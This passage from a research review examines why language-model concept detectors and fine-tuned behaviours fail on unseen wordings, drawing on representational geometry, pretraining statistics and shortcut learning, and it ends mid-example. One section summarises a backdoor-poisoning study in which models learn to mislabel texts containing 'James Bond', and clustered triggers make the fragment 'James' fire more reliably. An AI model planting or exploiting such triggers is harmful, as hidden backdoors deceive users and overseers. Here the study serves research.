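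The same amount of spread is therefore less harmful when it extends over many directions. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) point out in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that high-dimensional clouds are better for learning a new category from a few examples, although low-dimensional ones are better for separating many known categories.

### A compact concept and a scattered one

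The table gives the error for a compact concept with a signal of 1 and for a scattered one with twice the spread, which reduces the signal to 0.25. In both cases, the dimension is 20, both overlaps are 0.04, and the two clouds are the same size, so the bias is zero.

| Trained wordings | Signal 1, overlaps 0.04 | Signal 0.25, overlaps 0.04 | Signal 0.25, overlaps 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 36% | 32% |
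| 5 | 2% | 30% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% | 27% | 11% |

For the compact concept with five trained wordings, the ratio is ½ × 1 / √(0.01 + 0.008 + 0.04) = 2.08, which gives an error of 2%. For the scattered concept, the numerator is a quarter as large, so the ratio is 0.52 and the error is 30%.

The two scattered columns differ in the shape of the clouds. In one, the clouds grow without changing shape, so the share of variation along the line between the centres stays at 4%, and the overlaps shrink with the signal to 0.01. In the other, the overlaps stay at 0.04, which means that 16% of the variation lies along that line. The wordings are then more spread out, and a larger share of the spread is in an unfavourable direction.

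In either case, more examples cannot make up for the scatter. They improve the learner's estimates of the two centres, so every term divided by *m* shrinks towards zero, but the pregnancy overlap is not divided by *m*. Some wordings lie closer to the neutral centre, and would still do so if the learner knew both centres exactly. With these numbers, training on a single wording of the compact concept gives a lower error than training on unlimited wordings of the scattered one.

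This floor applies to a learner that uses only averages. A learner that also uses how the wordings vary can choose a different direction, as the Fisher discriminant does, and can eventually reach zero error if a flat boundary separates the clouds. But it needs examples to learn how the wordings vary. Sorscher and colleagues tested a learner of this kind on image data, one that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With up to roughly eight examples per concept, it did about as well as simple averaging. Braun and colleagues trained on six wordings, which is within that range.

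### When one cloud is larger than the other

When one cloud is more scattered than the other, the error on held-out wordings from the more scattered cloud can exceed 50%. Suppose the pregnancy cloud has size 1 and the neutral cloud has size 0.25, where size is the average squared distance from the centre, and the squared distance between the two centres is 0.25. The learner sees one example of each. A held-out pregnancy wording lies at an average squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the trained one, because both are scattered around the same centre. Its average squared distance from the neutral example is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so it is usually closer to the neutral example than to the trained pregnancy wording.

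With a dimension of 20 and overlaps of 0.01, the formula gives an error of 83% for one trained wording and 37% for five, and the error approaches 11% as the number of wordings grows. The bias shrinks with more examples because the average of many scattered points lies close to their true centre.

Sorscher and colleagues found such lopsided errors in an image network. After training on one picture of each of two flowers, it recognised 87% of prairie gentian pictures but only 44% of plumbago pictures, which is worse than guessing.

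Neutral sentences can be about anything, so they often form the larger cloud. The bias then favours the concept, and the learner detects more held-out wordings but also raises more false alarms. The bias is more likely to work against the concept when the neutral examples all resemble one another, for instance because they share a template. For a given learner, bias only shifts the cutoff, so it can greatly reduce the detection rate without lowering the AUROC.

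### Two groups of wordings

The formula assumes that the held-out wordings come from the same cloud as the trained ones. This is reasonable if someone chose the training set at random from a thousand ways of mentioning a pregnancy, but wrong if the wordings form two separate groups, perhaps explicit statements in one and remarks about scans and due dates in the other, and all the training sentences come from one group.

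Sorscher and colleagues derived a second formula for another purpose, but it also covers this case. They had built averages for unfamiliar animals and objects using only the words for them, and these averages did not match the centres of the picture clouds. The error then depends on which average is closer to the centre of the test cloud.

Suppose the learner has unlimited examples and both groups of wordings lie at a squared distance of 1 from the neutral centre. Each group has a size of 1, with 4% of its variation along the line the learner uses. The table gives the error on the indirect wordings, calculated from that formula.

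| Squared distance between the two groups | Trained on explicit wordings only | Trained on both groups equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 3.9% |

At a squared distance of 1, the indirect wordings are as far from the explicit ones as from the neutral sentences, and the learner classifies them at chance. At a squared distance of 2, the directions from the neutral centre to the explicit and indirect wordings are at right angles. The indirect wordings then score no higher than neutral sentences along the learned direction, so the learner misses nearly all of them.

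Adding a few indirect wordings to the training set would help, whereas no number of explicit ones would. The choice of training sentences can therefore make such a concept look hopeless or easy to learn. This pattern also resembles the detection rates on OmniGen2, which suggest that a few sentences fail completely while the rest work perfectly. If the wordings formed a single cloud, detection would be more likely to decline gradually from central wordings to outlying ones.

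A large overall spread can therefore have two causes that call for different remedies. If the wordings form one wide cloud, extra examples soon stop helping and the learner needs a better direction. If the wordings form several tight groups, the learner needs at least one example from each. A single number for spread doesn't separate these cases, so the distances between individual wordings are worth checking too.

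### Tests on images and brains

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from vision. Sorscher and colleagues took a network that had learned to classify 1,000 kinds of object and gave it 1,000 new kinds, such as coatis and numbats. They left the network's weights unchanged and trained only the simple averaging learner on its activations. The learner distinguished pairs of new concepts with 92.0% accuracy after one training picture of each and 98.6% after five. With an untrained network's activations or raw pixels, accuracy was between about 50 and 65%. The theory's predicted errors closely matched the measured ones across pairs of concepts, even though real clouds are not the smooth ellipsoids it assumes.

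The theory also predicted errors based on recordings from 168 neurons in the macaque visual cortex, where accuracy with five examples averaged 84% over pairs drawn from 64 objects.

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, applied it to something closer to a meaning. Their networks trained on 35 rules for rows of shapes, such as having the same shape in every panel, and then had to match rows that followed five unseen rules. The geometry again predicted the errors well, and the signal was the main factor in which kinds of rule were hard.

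Training changed the clouds. Networks increased the signal by squeezing all the rules, including the unseen ones, into a few directions that suited the training rules. The network that generalised best gained the most signal, but its dimension fell and its overlap rose. If fine-tuning a language model has a similar effect, the synonym spread in the pretrained model may not be what matters afterwards. This concern doesn't apply to BAGEL's text activations, which fine-tuning left unchanged.

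Signal may also not always matter most. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) compared brain scans with image networks in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. The distance between cloud centres explained why some parts of the visual cortex support more accurate classification than others. In most of the networks, differences in accuracy between layers came mainly from dimension.

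### Clouds in language models

Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) extended the theory to language in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*. They applied it to activations from several layers of LLaMA-3-8B and confirmed that it also works for one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. The clouds changed from layer to layer in ways the researchers describe as unique to language models. The task was to classify categories of concepts from a few examples, which is closer to learning what counts as a fruit than to recognising a paraphrase of "I am pregnant".

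Scattered synonyms can explain differences between concepts only if some concepts have more scattered synonyms than others. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) provide indirect evidence of this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to things like the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They then measured how far and in which direction each word's activation moved.

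Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The rank correlation between neighbour density and size of movement ranged from −0.22 to −0.32 in four models at three depths. Abstract words also moved in more unusual directions than concrete ones. The correlation between a word's concreteness and its deviation from the average direction ranged from −0.21 to −0.41.

It would be premature to predict from Hu and colleagues' results that abstract concepts have larger wording gaps. They conclude that context moves abstract concepts in more variable directions, but their measure compares each word with other words in the same sentence. It therefore shows that abstract words differ more from one another in how they move, not that the uses of a single abstract word are more scattered. The experiment also varied the context of one word, whereas synonym spread concerns different words with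 one meaning. Even a correlation of −0.41 leaves more than 80% of the variation in ranks unexplained.

The same work gives a reason to doubt that synonym spread explains the results in Braun and colleagues. Hu and colleagues found that how words moved in one model helped to predict how they moved in another. In vision, Sorscher and colleagues found that different networks agreed strongly on which pairs of new concepts were hard. If language models arrange wordings in similar ways and the arrangement determines difficulty, similar concepts should be hard for different models. OmniGen2 and BAGEL showed no such agreement over ten concepts. This is weak evidence against spread as the main cause, because the comparison is small and two models can share a general pattern but differ on a particular sentence.

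### Clustered and dispersed triggers

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, varied the distance between triggers directly. They fine-tuned three language models to give a wrong label whenever a text contained the trigger name "James Bond". They trained other versions to do this for three names at once, with the two additional names either close to "James Bond" or further away.

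They measured closeness by the cosine similarity of the models' input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer processes them. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. The additional names came from the 10 nearest neighbours, from ranks 11 to 50, or from ranks 51 to 100. The table shows the percentage of times that "James" alone produced the wrong label.

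| Model | Trained on "James Bond" only | Ranks 1–10 | Ranks 11–50 | Ranks 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 42.7 | 70.9 | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 43.2 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 49.9 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 53.5 |

The complete names triggered the wrong label 87 to 99% of the time in every three-name version, so distance made almost no difference to them. But it greatly affected the fragment "James" on its own. Training on three clustered names raised the fragment's rate by 28 to 30 points over training on one name, while three dispersed names raised it by less than 4. The models gave the wrong label to about 20% of texts with an untrained name. Clustered training also made the trigger more robust to interruption: with 20 other words between "James" and "Bond", LLaMA still gave the wrong label 86.4% of the time, against 45.7% after dispersed training.

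Every three-name version learned the same number of triggers, so the clustered versions' advantage can't come from learning more of them. The order is the same in all three models, and the result fits the idea that nearby examples reinforce one another.

The test is still only loosely related to synonyms. Names close together in embedding space don't mean the same thing, and the test used parts of a trained phrase instead of new wordings. The nearest neighbours of "James" tend to be other first names, such as Jim and John, so a clustered model may have learned to react to men's first names in general. A closer test would train on synonyms at different distances and measure the reaction to a synonym left out of every training set.

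### Predicting failures in advance

A geometric explanation would be much more useful if it identified the failing wordings before anyone tested them. *Adversarial Concept Search*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, tries to do this in language models.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict when a model will fail to combine two facts it can recall separately. A model may correctly recall who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet give the wrong answer when asked what year the author of *1984* was born.

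The researchers recorded the activations for the two simple questions separately and measured the angle between them. They predicted that the combination would be reliable when the activations were nearly at right angles, and prone to failure when they pointed in similar directions and so interfered with each other. Making this prediction didn't require running the combined question. On Llama-3.2-3B, when questions were grouped by predicted interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. Correlations between group averages are usually much stronger than those for single questions, so the method may be less precise for each question than this figure suggests. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similarly strong relationships.

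In a second task, they predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. They based each prediction on the activation for the English question and the main directions of variation in text in the other language. The predictions beat the baseline for every language on Llama-3.2-3B, and for every language except Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Chinese may have been an exception because Qwen learned many facts directly in Chinese and didn't need to combine an English fact with another language.

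Lu and colleagues found that angles between a language model's activations can predict failures on unseen inputs. That finding carries over here, although they did not test paraphrases. Closeness is a problem in their work because different concepts can interfere when they lie close together, but it is desirable for two wordings of one concept.

The raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt, so Lu and colleagues had to subtract the average activation of each type before the angles became informative. Measurements of synonym spread have the same problem. "I am pregnant" and "I am bankrupt" share a sentence form that "My due date is coming up next month" lacks, so the raw distances between these sentences may reflect form more than meaning.

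In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared image classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar categories and found that those with more compressed clouds did worse on new categories. Two measures were especially informative as warning signs: the effective dimension of the clouds, and a "utility" score that falls when a network compresses the variation within a category inefficiently.

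Chou and colleagues then applied these markers to publicly available networks that come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on the original task. Using the markers, they picked the set that would do better on new categories in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. They report that the usual method, picking the more accurate set, was right 37% of the time.

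The advantage is less impressive than it looks, because the markers favoured the older weights for all but one of the networks in these comparisons. By the published scores, always choosing the older weights, without measuring any geometry, would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases (67%).

Another, more basic reason not to apply the markers to held-out wordings is that they predicted performance on new categories but not on noisy or blurred pictures of familiar ones. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor for those pictures. A held-out wording resembles a blurred picture, since the concept stays the same and only its form changes. Chou and colleagues leave the extension to language as an open problem.

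### Measuring spread and the wording gap together

None of these experiments measured how spread out a concept's wordings are in a language model and compared that with the wording gap for the same concept. The data from Braun and colleagues would allow a first attempt at this comparison. BAGEL is the better candidate because its text activations were the same before and after training.

Correlating each concept's spread with its detection rate would have little statistical power. With thirteen concepts, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level. Eleven wordings are also too few to measure dimension, because eleven points vary in at most ten directions. A cloud with a true dimension of 20 would appear to have no more than 10.

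Predicting the result for each sentence would be more informative. After removing the effect of sentence form, a researcher can calculate whether each held-out wording's activation is closer to the average of the six trained wordings or to the average of the neutral sentences. With thirteen concepts and five held-out wordings each, this gives 65 predictions to compare with 65 detection rates. If the failing sentences are closer to the neutral average, scatter is a plausible cause. If they are well inside the cluster of trained wordings, the model already groups them with those wordings but does not use that grouping to detect the concept.

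## What pretraining does with words that mean the same

The distances between wordings come mostly from pretraining on next-token prediction. This training doesn't label "pregnant" and "expecting" as synonyms, so the model can connect them only through the texts in which they appear, and only to the extent that the connection improves its predictions.

### How prediction moves words together or apart

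To predict a token, the model condenses the text so far into one list of numbers, *h*. Each token *v* in its vocabulary also has a list, *E*ᵥ, and

probability of *v* ∝ exp(*E*ᵥ · *h*)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. For any two words, this gives

(*E*(sofa) − *E*(couch)) · *h* = log(probability of "sofa" / probability of "couch")

If the two words are equally likely after every text, the left side is always zero, and both words can have the same list. But if "sofa" is three times as likely as "couch" after "three-seater", the difference between the lists must give log 3, or about 1.1, for that text, so the lists can't be identical.

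Wang (2026) proves a formal version of this in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*. The theorem compares two words' contexts using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the words are distributed over contexts in exactly the same way and 1 if they never share a context. If predictions are perfect and *h* meets a technical condition on how much it varies, words at distance 0 get identical lists, and words at a large distance get lists that stay apart. In a simulation with 16 groups of artificial words, the distances between the groups' lists correlated at 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, although the model was trained without group labels.

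Words that appear in similar contexts can differ in meaning, as "hot" and "cold" do. "Expecting" can mean "pregnant", but it also often precedes "a parcel", where "pregnant" would make no sense. Prediction tends to group words by topic and use more than by meaning. In a small example from *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), words and contexts about animals end up on one side and those about plants on the other.

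The theorem covers single tokens, but most wordings are sentences. A sentence has no *E*, but it produces an *h*, and two texts with the same likely continuations can have the same *h*. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes a line of research in which next-token probabilities align the representations of different texts in this way. "I am pregnant" and "My due date is coming up next month" both make a later mention of a baby more likely, which is a reason to represent them similarly. "I am with child" does too, but it also suggests old-fashioned prose will follow. A model that predicts well has to represent both the shared meaning and the difference in style.

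### Shared and separate representations

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied when a model forms one representation for two ways of stating a fact and when it forms two. They trained small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, from scratch on invented facts about the city or year of a person's birth or death. They wrote sentence templates for these facts and split the templates arbitrarily into two sets, which they called languages. By default, the only words the two sets shared were names, cities and years.

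Up to 30% of the facts appeared in both languages. Each of the others appeared in only one, with at least one of that language's templates held out. After training, the models recalled these single-language facts with over 99% accuracy on the held-out templates and 40 to 100% accuracy in the other language, depending on the training data.

Models that transferred facts well had similar activations for the same fact in both languages. In models that transferred them badly, the activations went through an early phase of grouping sentences by language instead of by content. Blum and colleagues measured how similar the activations for one fact were across languages, relative to their similarity within a language. This score correlated with accuracy across languages at 0.97.

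Two properties of the data encouraged separate representations. The first was how well the language predicted the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so recognising the language helps a model guess the city before it has learned the fact. Blum and colleagues added the same number of new facts in two ways, either evening out such differences or exaggerating them. Transfer was worst when they exaggerated the differences.

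The other property was how easily a model could identify the language. With whole words as tokens, nearly every token revealed the language. Transfer improved with single letters as tokens, when a model had to combine many of them to recognise the language. Putting one language in capitals made it easy to identify again, and transfer got worse.

Transfer could also differ between types of fact, even with the same model and the same sets of templates. One model recalled both years and cities perfectly within a language, but across languages it recalled only years perfectly.

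Since these "languages" are only sets of templates, part of the result applies directly to phrasings. The 99% accuracy shows that a new phrasing of a fact need not reduce accuracy if the model has seen it used for other facts. Accuracy drops when phrasings fall into groups that are easy to tell apart and differ in content. English has such groups. For example, clinical notes are easy to tell apart from family chat and mention different things, so a model might represent a pregnancy in a clinical note partly separately from one in a text message. Nobody has tested this prediction on held-out wordings.

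The analogy is weaker for everyday phrasings, which share many words and often appear in the same documents. Blum and colleagues tested a version closer to this situation, in which no single token revealed the language. Adding templates improved transfer substantially there, whereas ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not. This suggests that variety in phrasing matters more than the amount of text, at least in very small models that learn four types of fact.

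### Sharing a word and sharing a meaning

Even within one language, models keep close track of which word they have read. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared activations for pairs of sentences in four conditions:

- the same word with the same meaning, such as "bank" for a lender in both sentences
- the same word with different meanings, such as "bank" for a lender and for the side of a river
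- different words with the same meaning
- different words with different meanings.

One study tested nine models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, on 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. All nine models represented two uses of the same word with different meanings as more similar than two synonyms.

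Their main measure divides the difference between the two middle conditions by the difference between the first and the last. If sharing a word adds *W* to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds *M*, the ratio is (*W* − *M*) / (*W* + *M*), and the word's share of the total is (1 + ratio) / 2. The table converts the published ratios into shares.

| Model | First layer, word / meaning (%) | Last layer, word / meaning (%) |
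|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83 / 17 | 60 / 40 |
| GPT-2 | 87 / 13 | 65 / 35 |
| Pythia-12B | 96 / 4 | 64 / 36 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 96 / 4 | 63 / 37 |

For LLaMA-2-70B, the word accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, averaged across layers. That figure is rougher because the conversion assumes that the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa found deviations from this assumption of less than 0.04, which is small for most of the models but not for this one, where the similarities in the two middle conditions were only 0.117 and 0.076.

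Under this pattern, the activation at "expecting" in a sentence about a baby would be closer to the one at "expecting" in a sentence about a parcel than to the one at "pregnant". But Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the word itself, where the choice of word should matter most. A probe or a trained behaviour can also use activations at the end of the sentence, where the model has more context to combine.

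The shared meaning is also easier to find than these percentages suggest. In most models, fewer than 1% of neurons responded very differently to two senses of a word, yet a classifier using only those neurons in GPT-2 identified the right sense 91.1% of the time. A much stronger signal for the word itself accompanies the meaning. Removing 20 directions associated with word identity shrank the advantage of sharing a word by 37 to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it.

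### Words split into several tokens

Common words are usually single tokens, whereas rare ones are often split into several that the model has to combine. This could make a rare synonym harder to group with a common one, but words with different tokens can still share a representation.

Serbian allows an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used five Gemma models to compare sentences in the two alphabets, which share no tokens. Karne broke down each activation with a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes it as a small set of active features chosen from many thousands. Karne then measured overlap by dividing the number of features active for both sentences by the number active for either.

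| Pair of sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different alphabets | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same alphabet or both in English | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different alphabets | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different alphabets | 0.28 |

Switching alphabets replaced every token but changed the features slightly less than a paraphrase did, with an overlap of 0.58 compared with 0.54. That difference is small for a test with 30 sentences and their paraphrases, but both values are far above the overlap for unrelated sentences. The result also fits Blum and colleagues' account. The alphabet is very easy to identify, but Serbians write about the same subjects in both alphabets, so it carries little information about what comes next. A rare synonym lacks this advantage because its contexts can differ from those of the common word.

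*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested more directly whether splitting harms rare words. The researchers tested published language models, compressed by storing the weights with less precision, on 429 rare English words. If splitting were the problem, models with larger vocabularies should lose fewer definitions, because they keep more words whole. Vocabulary size had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with the damage from compression, against 0.72 for the number of parameters. This is evidence against splitting as a main cause, but it is indirect, since vocabulary size does not show which of the 429 words each model split.

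### Rare words and rare connections

Rarity is a more plausible problem. The theorem in Wang has an error margin equal to the square root of the average prediction error divided by the frequency of the rarer word. For a word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens, a margin of 0.1 would require an average error of 0.0000001, which is unrealistically small for natural text. At larger errors, the margin soon exceeds 1, the greatest possible distance, and the theorem no longer constrains where the word ends up. The theorem therefore explains which way training pushes words but guarantees little about most of the vocabulary.

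Singh and colleagues found that compressing models also made them forget rare words more than common ones. At the strongest compression, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters could no longer define 20 to 67% of the words they had defined correctly before. They could usually still use these words in fluent sentences. One model that no longer knew that a "dirge" is a mournful song wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". Putting a word in a plausible position evidently takes less knowledge than connecting it to its meaning.

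How often two terms appear together may matter more than how often each appears. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For some relations, a single linear formula can turn the model's activation for any country into the activation for the matching city. They scored each formula by how often using it changed the model's answer as intended.

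The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms occurred together in pretraining, and at 0.66 with the frequency of the first term alone. Scores were consistently high once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in pretraining this happened. If synonyms behave like these facts, the relevant count is how often "due date" appears near "pregnant", and that connection could pass the threshold in one model but not in another. This would be one reason why two models generalise poorly on different concepts.

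Research on names suggests that models pool some, but not all, of what they learn about a thing across its names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on questions using a particular name for something depended on both that name's frequency and the combined frequency of all the thing's names. For the standard name, the combined frequency mattered and the name's own frequency added little. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a fact's frequency doesn't fully explain whether a model learns it, and that the form of the name in the text, such as "Donald Trump" or "the 47th president", also seems to matter.

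### True and false statements in unfamiliar form

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, examined what happens inside a model when a familiar statement takes an unfamiliar form. They studied the concept of truth, testing how well true and false statements could be told apart in ten open models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets. The simplest contained short statements about subjects such as cities and animals. In the other three, each item was a question followed by a right or wrong answer.

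They altered the text by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering words as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, and translating it into French or Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the correct label. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts the text badly. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. They could check this measure on OLMo because its training data is public. Versions with higher perplexity contained fewer word sequences that were common in the data, with a correlation of −0.69.

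Three methods separated true from false statements. Two were probes, one linear and one a small neural network, that read the activation at the last token. The third prompted the model to judge whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers. On the simplest dataset, all three reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B but got worse as perplexity rose. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for prompting.

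These slopes are useful mainly for comparison. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be lower than −1, and some of theirs are as low as −5.30. Several slopes for the two Gemma models are close to zero or positive, so the paper's claim that performance fell for every model and dataset is too strong.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on text with the same alteration, so the experiment tests the representation. If a probe trained on clean statements failed on misspelled ones, the model might still separate true from false along a different direction. A probe trained on misspelled statements can find that direction if it exists. When even this probe does worse, the activations contain less usable information about truth. The probes still have their usual limits, since each one learns from a finite number of examples,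 and the layer was chosen using the clean text.

A high score on this test doesn't show that the model groups the two versions together. Negation left the probes' AUROC almost unchanged, but earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. The model can apparently separate true from false in both forms while using a different direction for each. The experiment would not detect this gap, which appears only when researchers test a probe on wordings it was not trained on.

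### Is frequency the cause?

Within each dataset, the results look like an effect of frequency, because true and false statements were harder to separate when the text was less familiar. The pattern disappeared when Haller and colleagues compared 57 subjects from a standard exam-style benchmark using Llama 3.1 8B. The separation weakened much less for marketing and sociology than for history, although the history questions had lower perplexity and should have been more familiar.

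| Subject | Slope | AUROC before changes | Perplexity | Average sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | −0.20 | 0.64 | 19.3 | 19 |
| Sociology | −0.57 | 0.80 | 16.0 | 22 |
| Marketing | −0.79 | 0.91 | 15.4 | 27 |
| Prehistory | −0.83 | 0.79 | 14.0 | 22 |
| US history | −1.80 | 0.81 | 6.3 | 215 |
| World history | −2.04 | 0.83 | 8.5 | 238 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that more pretraining text on a subject may do little to improve robustness. Question length is a simpler explanation for much of the difference between subjects. The history questions include long passages and are about ten times as long as the others. Up to five typos raise the perplexity of a long passage much less than that of a short sentence, so even a modest loss of AUROC can produce a steep slope of AUROC against perplexity. Prehistory, which has short questions, has nearly the same slope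 as marketing. Electrical engineering, their example of an unfamiliar but robust subject, starts at an AUROC of 0.64, which can't fall far before reaching chance (0.5).

Perplexity is also a poor measure of how often a subject occurs in pretraining. It reflects how predictable the question's text is, and a long passage becomes easier to predict as it goes on. The comparison therefore neither supports nor rules out an effect of the subject's frequency.

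The link within each dataset is also weaker evidence for the frequency explanation than it seems. A typo makes text rarer, but it can also destroy the word that decides whether a statement is true. Translation is a cleaner test because it keeps the content and produces ordinary sentences. It sharply reduced AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, which we would not expect if unfamiliar text were the only cause. Ait Hou and Hwa also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a word's frequency and the measure of how much word identity outweighs meaning.

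A model probably needs a minimum number of examples to connect a wording with its meaning, as the thresholds in Merullo and colleagues suggest, but beyond that point more examples probably explain little. Most of the disclosures in Braun and colleagues are ordinary English, so a lack of examples seems unlikely to be the main reason for the differences between them. Checking this would require counting how often the phrases occur together in the pretraining data, which nobody has done for those models.

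### Synonyms that people would not choose

A model can also group words differently from a thesaurus. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. In one case, the training examples paired requests for an answer described by the new word with single-sentence replies. The researchers then asked the model for synonyms of the new word and tried them in its place.

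One suggestion was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Both models responded as if "lack" were a synonym for "brief", though few people would list it as one.

The opposite also happened. For a new word that meant a long answer, Gemma suggested "detailed" and "lengthy", which a person might well choose. "Detailed" made the answers slightly shorter, and "lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap between normal answers and the long ones in the training data.

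Some of the stranger suggested synonyms come from how the new words were initialised. Hewitt and colleagues initialised each new word with the embedding of an existing one, which was "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four. The new words evidently kept part of the old meaning, since the suggested synonyms for a short answer included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and those for an answer that often uses the word "like" included "solitary", "lone" and "single". "Precise" still closed 48% of the gap to short answers, so the link with brevity is real, but "lone" and "single" had almost no effect. Trying random adjectives in the same request would show how much of the shortening is specific to the suggested words.

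In research on held-out wordings, a paraphrase set reflects its writers' sense of which sentences mean the same. The model may represent some of these sentences quite differently from the rest, and the set may lack others that the model represents similarly.

Models also differ in these details. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared the distances between sentences in 16 models. Over all pairs of sentences from web text, the rank correlation between two models' distances averaged about 0.53. For each sentence's nearest neighbours, it was only about 0.10. Among 50 paraphrases of the same sentence, it was 0.50, so models agree moderately on which paraphrases are far apart. A sentence about pregnancy could therefore be an outlier in OmniGen2 but not in BAGEL, so their differences in which concepts are hard are weaker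 evidence against synonym spread.

### Larger models

Larger models generally represent content more independently of its form, but the improvement is uneven. In Karne, the overlap between the same sentence in two alphabets rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma model (270 million parameters) to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion). The overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase in a different alphabet stayed between 0.47 and 0.49. But the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21, so the paraphrase was much easier to distinguish from unrelated sentences in the largest model.

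Larger models also seem to need fewer examples, since the threshold Merullo and colleagues found for OLMo-7B was about a quarter of the one for OLMo-1B. Unusual splits of words into tokens affect larger models somewhat less. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that random splits reduced scores on a multilingual mathematics test by 21% in a 4-billion-parameter model and by 16% in a 14-billion-parameter one.

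The dominance of word identity changes much less with model size. In the last layer, sharing a word accounts for 60 to 65% of the combined effect in BERT-base, GPT-2 and models a hundred times larger. In LLaMA-2-70B, two senses of a word are still closer together than two synonyms.

Haller and colleagues found opposite effects of model size depending on the method. On the simplest dataset, the slope for the neural-network probe steepened from −0.43 in Llama 3.1 8B to −1.53 in the 70B version, which suggests that the larger model's representation is more fragile. But the slope for the direct question flattened from −0.64 to −0.37, which suggests that the representation is more robust. The probe's steeper slope may be a result of its training, because the larger model has longer activation vectors and the probe had no more statements to learn from. The direct question requires no training,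 so it avoids this problem.

Behavioural tests show that size alone doesn't remove sensitivity to wording. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) examined whether models give in when a user challenges their answers, with each challenge worded in three ways. All four models, including the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, were only moderately consistent across wordings in whether they gave in.

The comparisons of model internals across sizes stop at 70 billion parameters and use open models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. The closest evidence for those stronger models comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that messages that never named an emotion still activated the direction for the right emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied only one model, so we can't tell whether its size explains the result.

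## Why training can settle on particular words instead of the meaning

Fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to the word "pregnant" rather than to its meaning, even if the pretrained model already groups "I am pregnant" with "My due date is coming up next month". When the word appears in every training sentence that should trigger the behaviour and in no neutral one, adding more sentences of the same sort can't separate the word from the meaning. Which one the model learns then depends on which is easier for it to use.

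In this training set, the word "pregnant" is a *surface cue*, a feature of the text's form that predicts the right label. Researchers call reliance on such cues *shortcut learning*.

### A word and a meaning in competition

A learner with two weights is enough to show how this works. It computes a score for each sentence:

score = *a* × (word feature) + *b* × (concept feature)

In "I am pregnant", the word feature has a strength of 2 and the concept feature has a strength of 1. Both are 0 in neutral sentences. The learner must score the trained sentence 5, and it reacts to any score above 2.5.

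Any weights with 2*a* + *b* = 5 fit the training data perfectly, including these three pairs:

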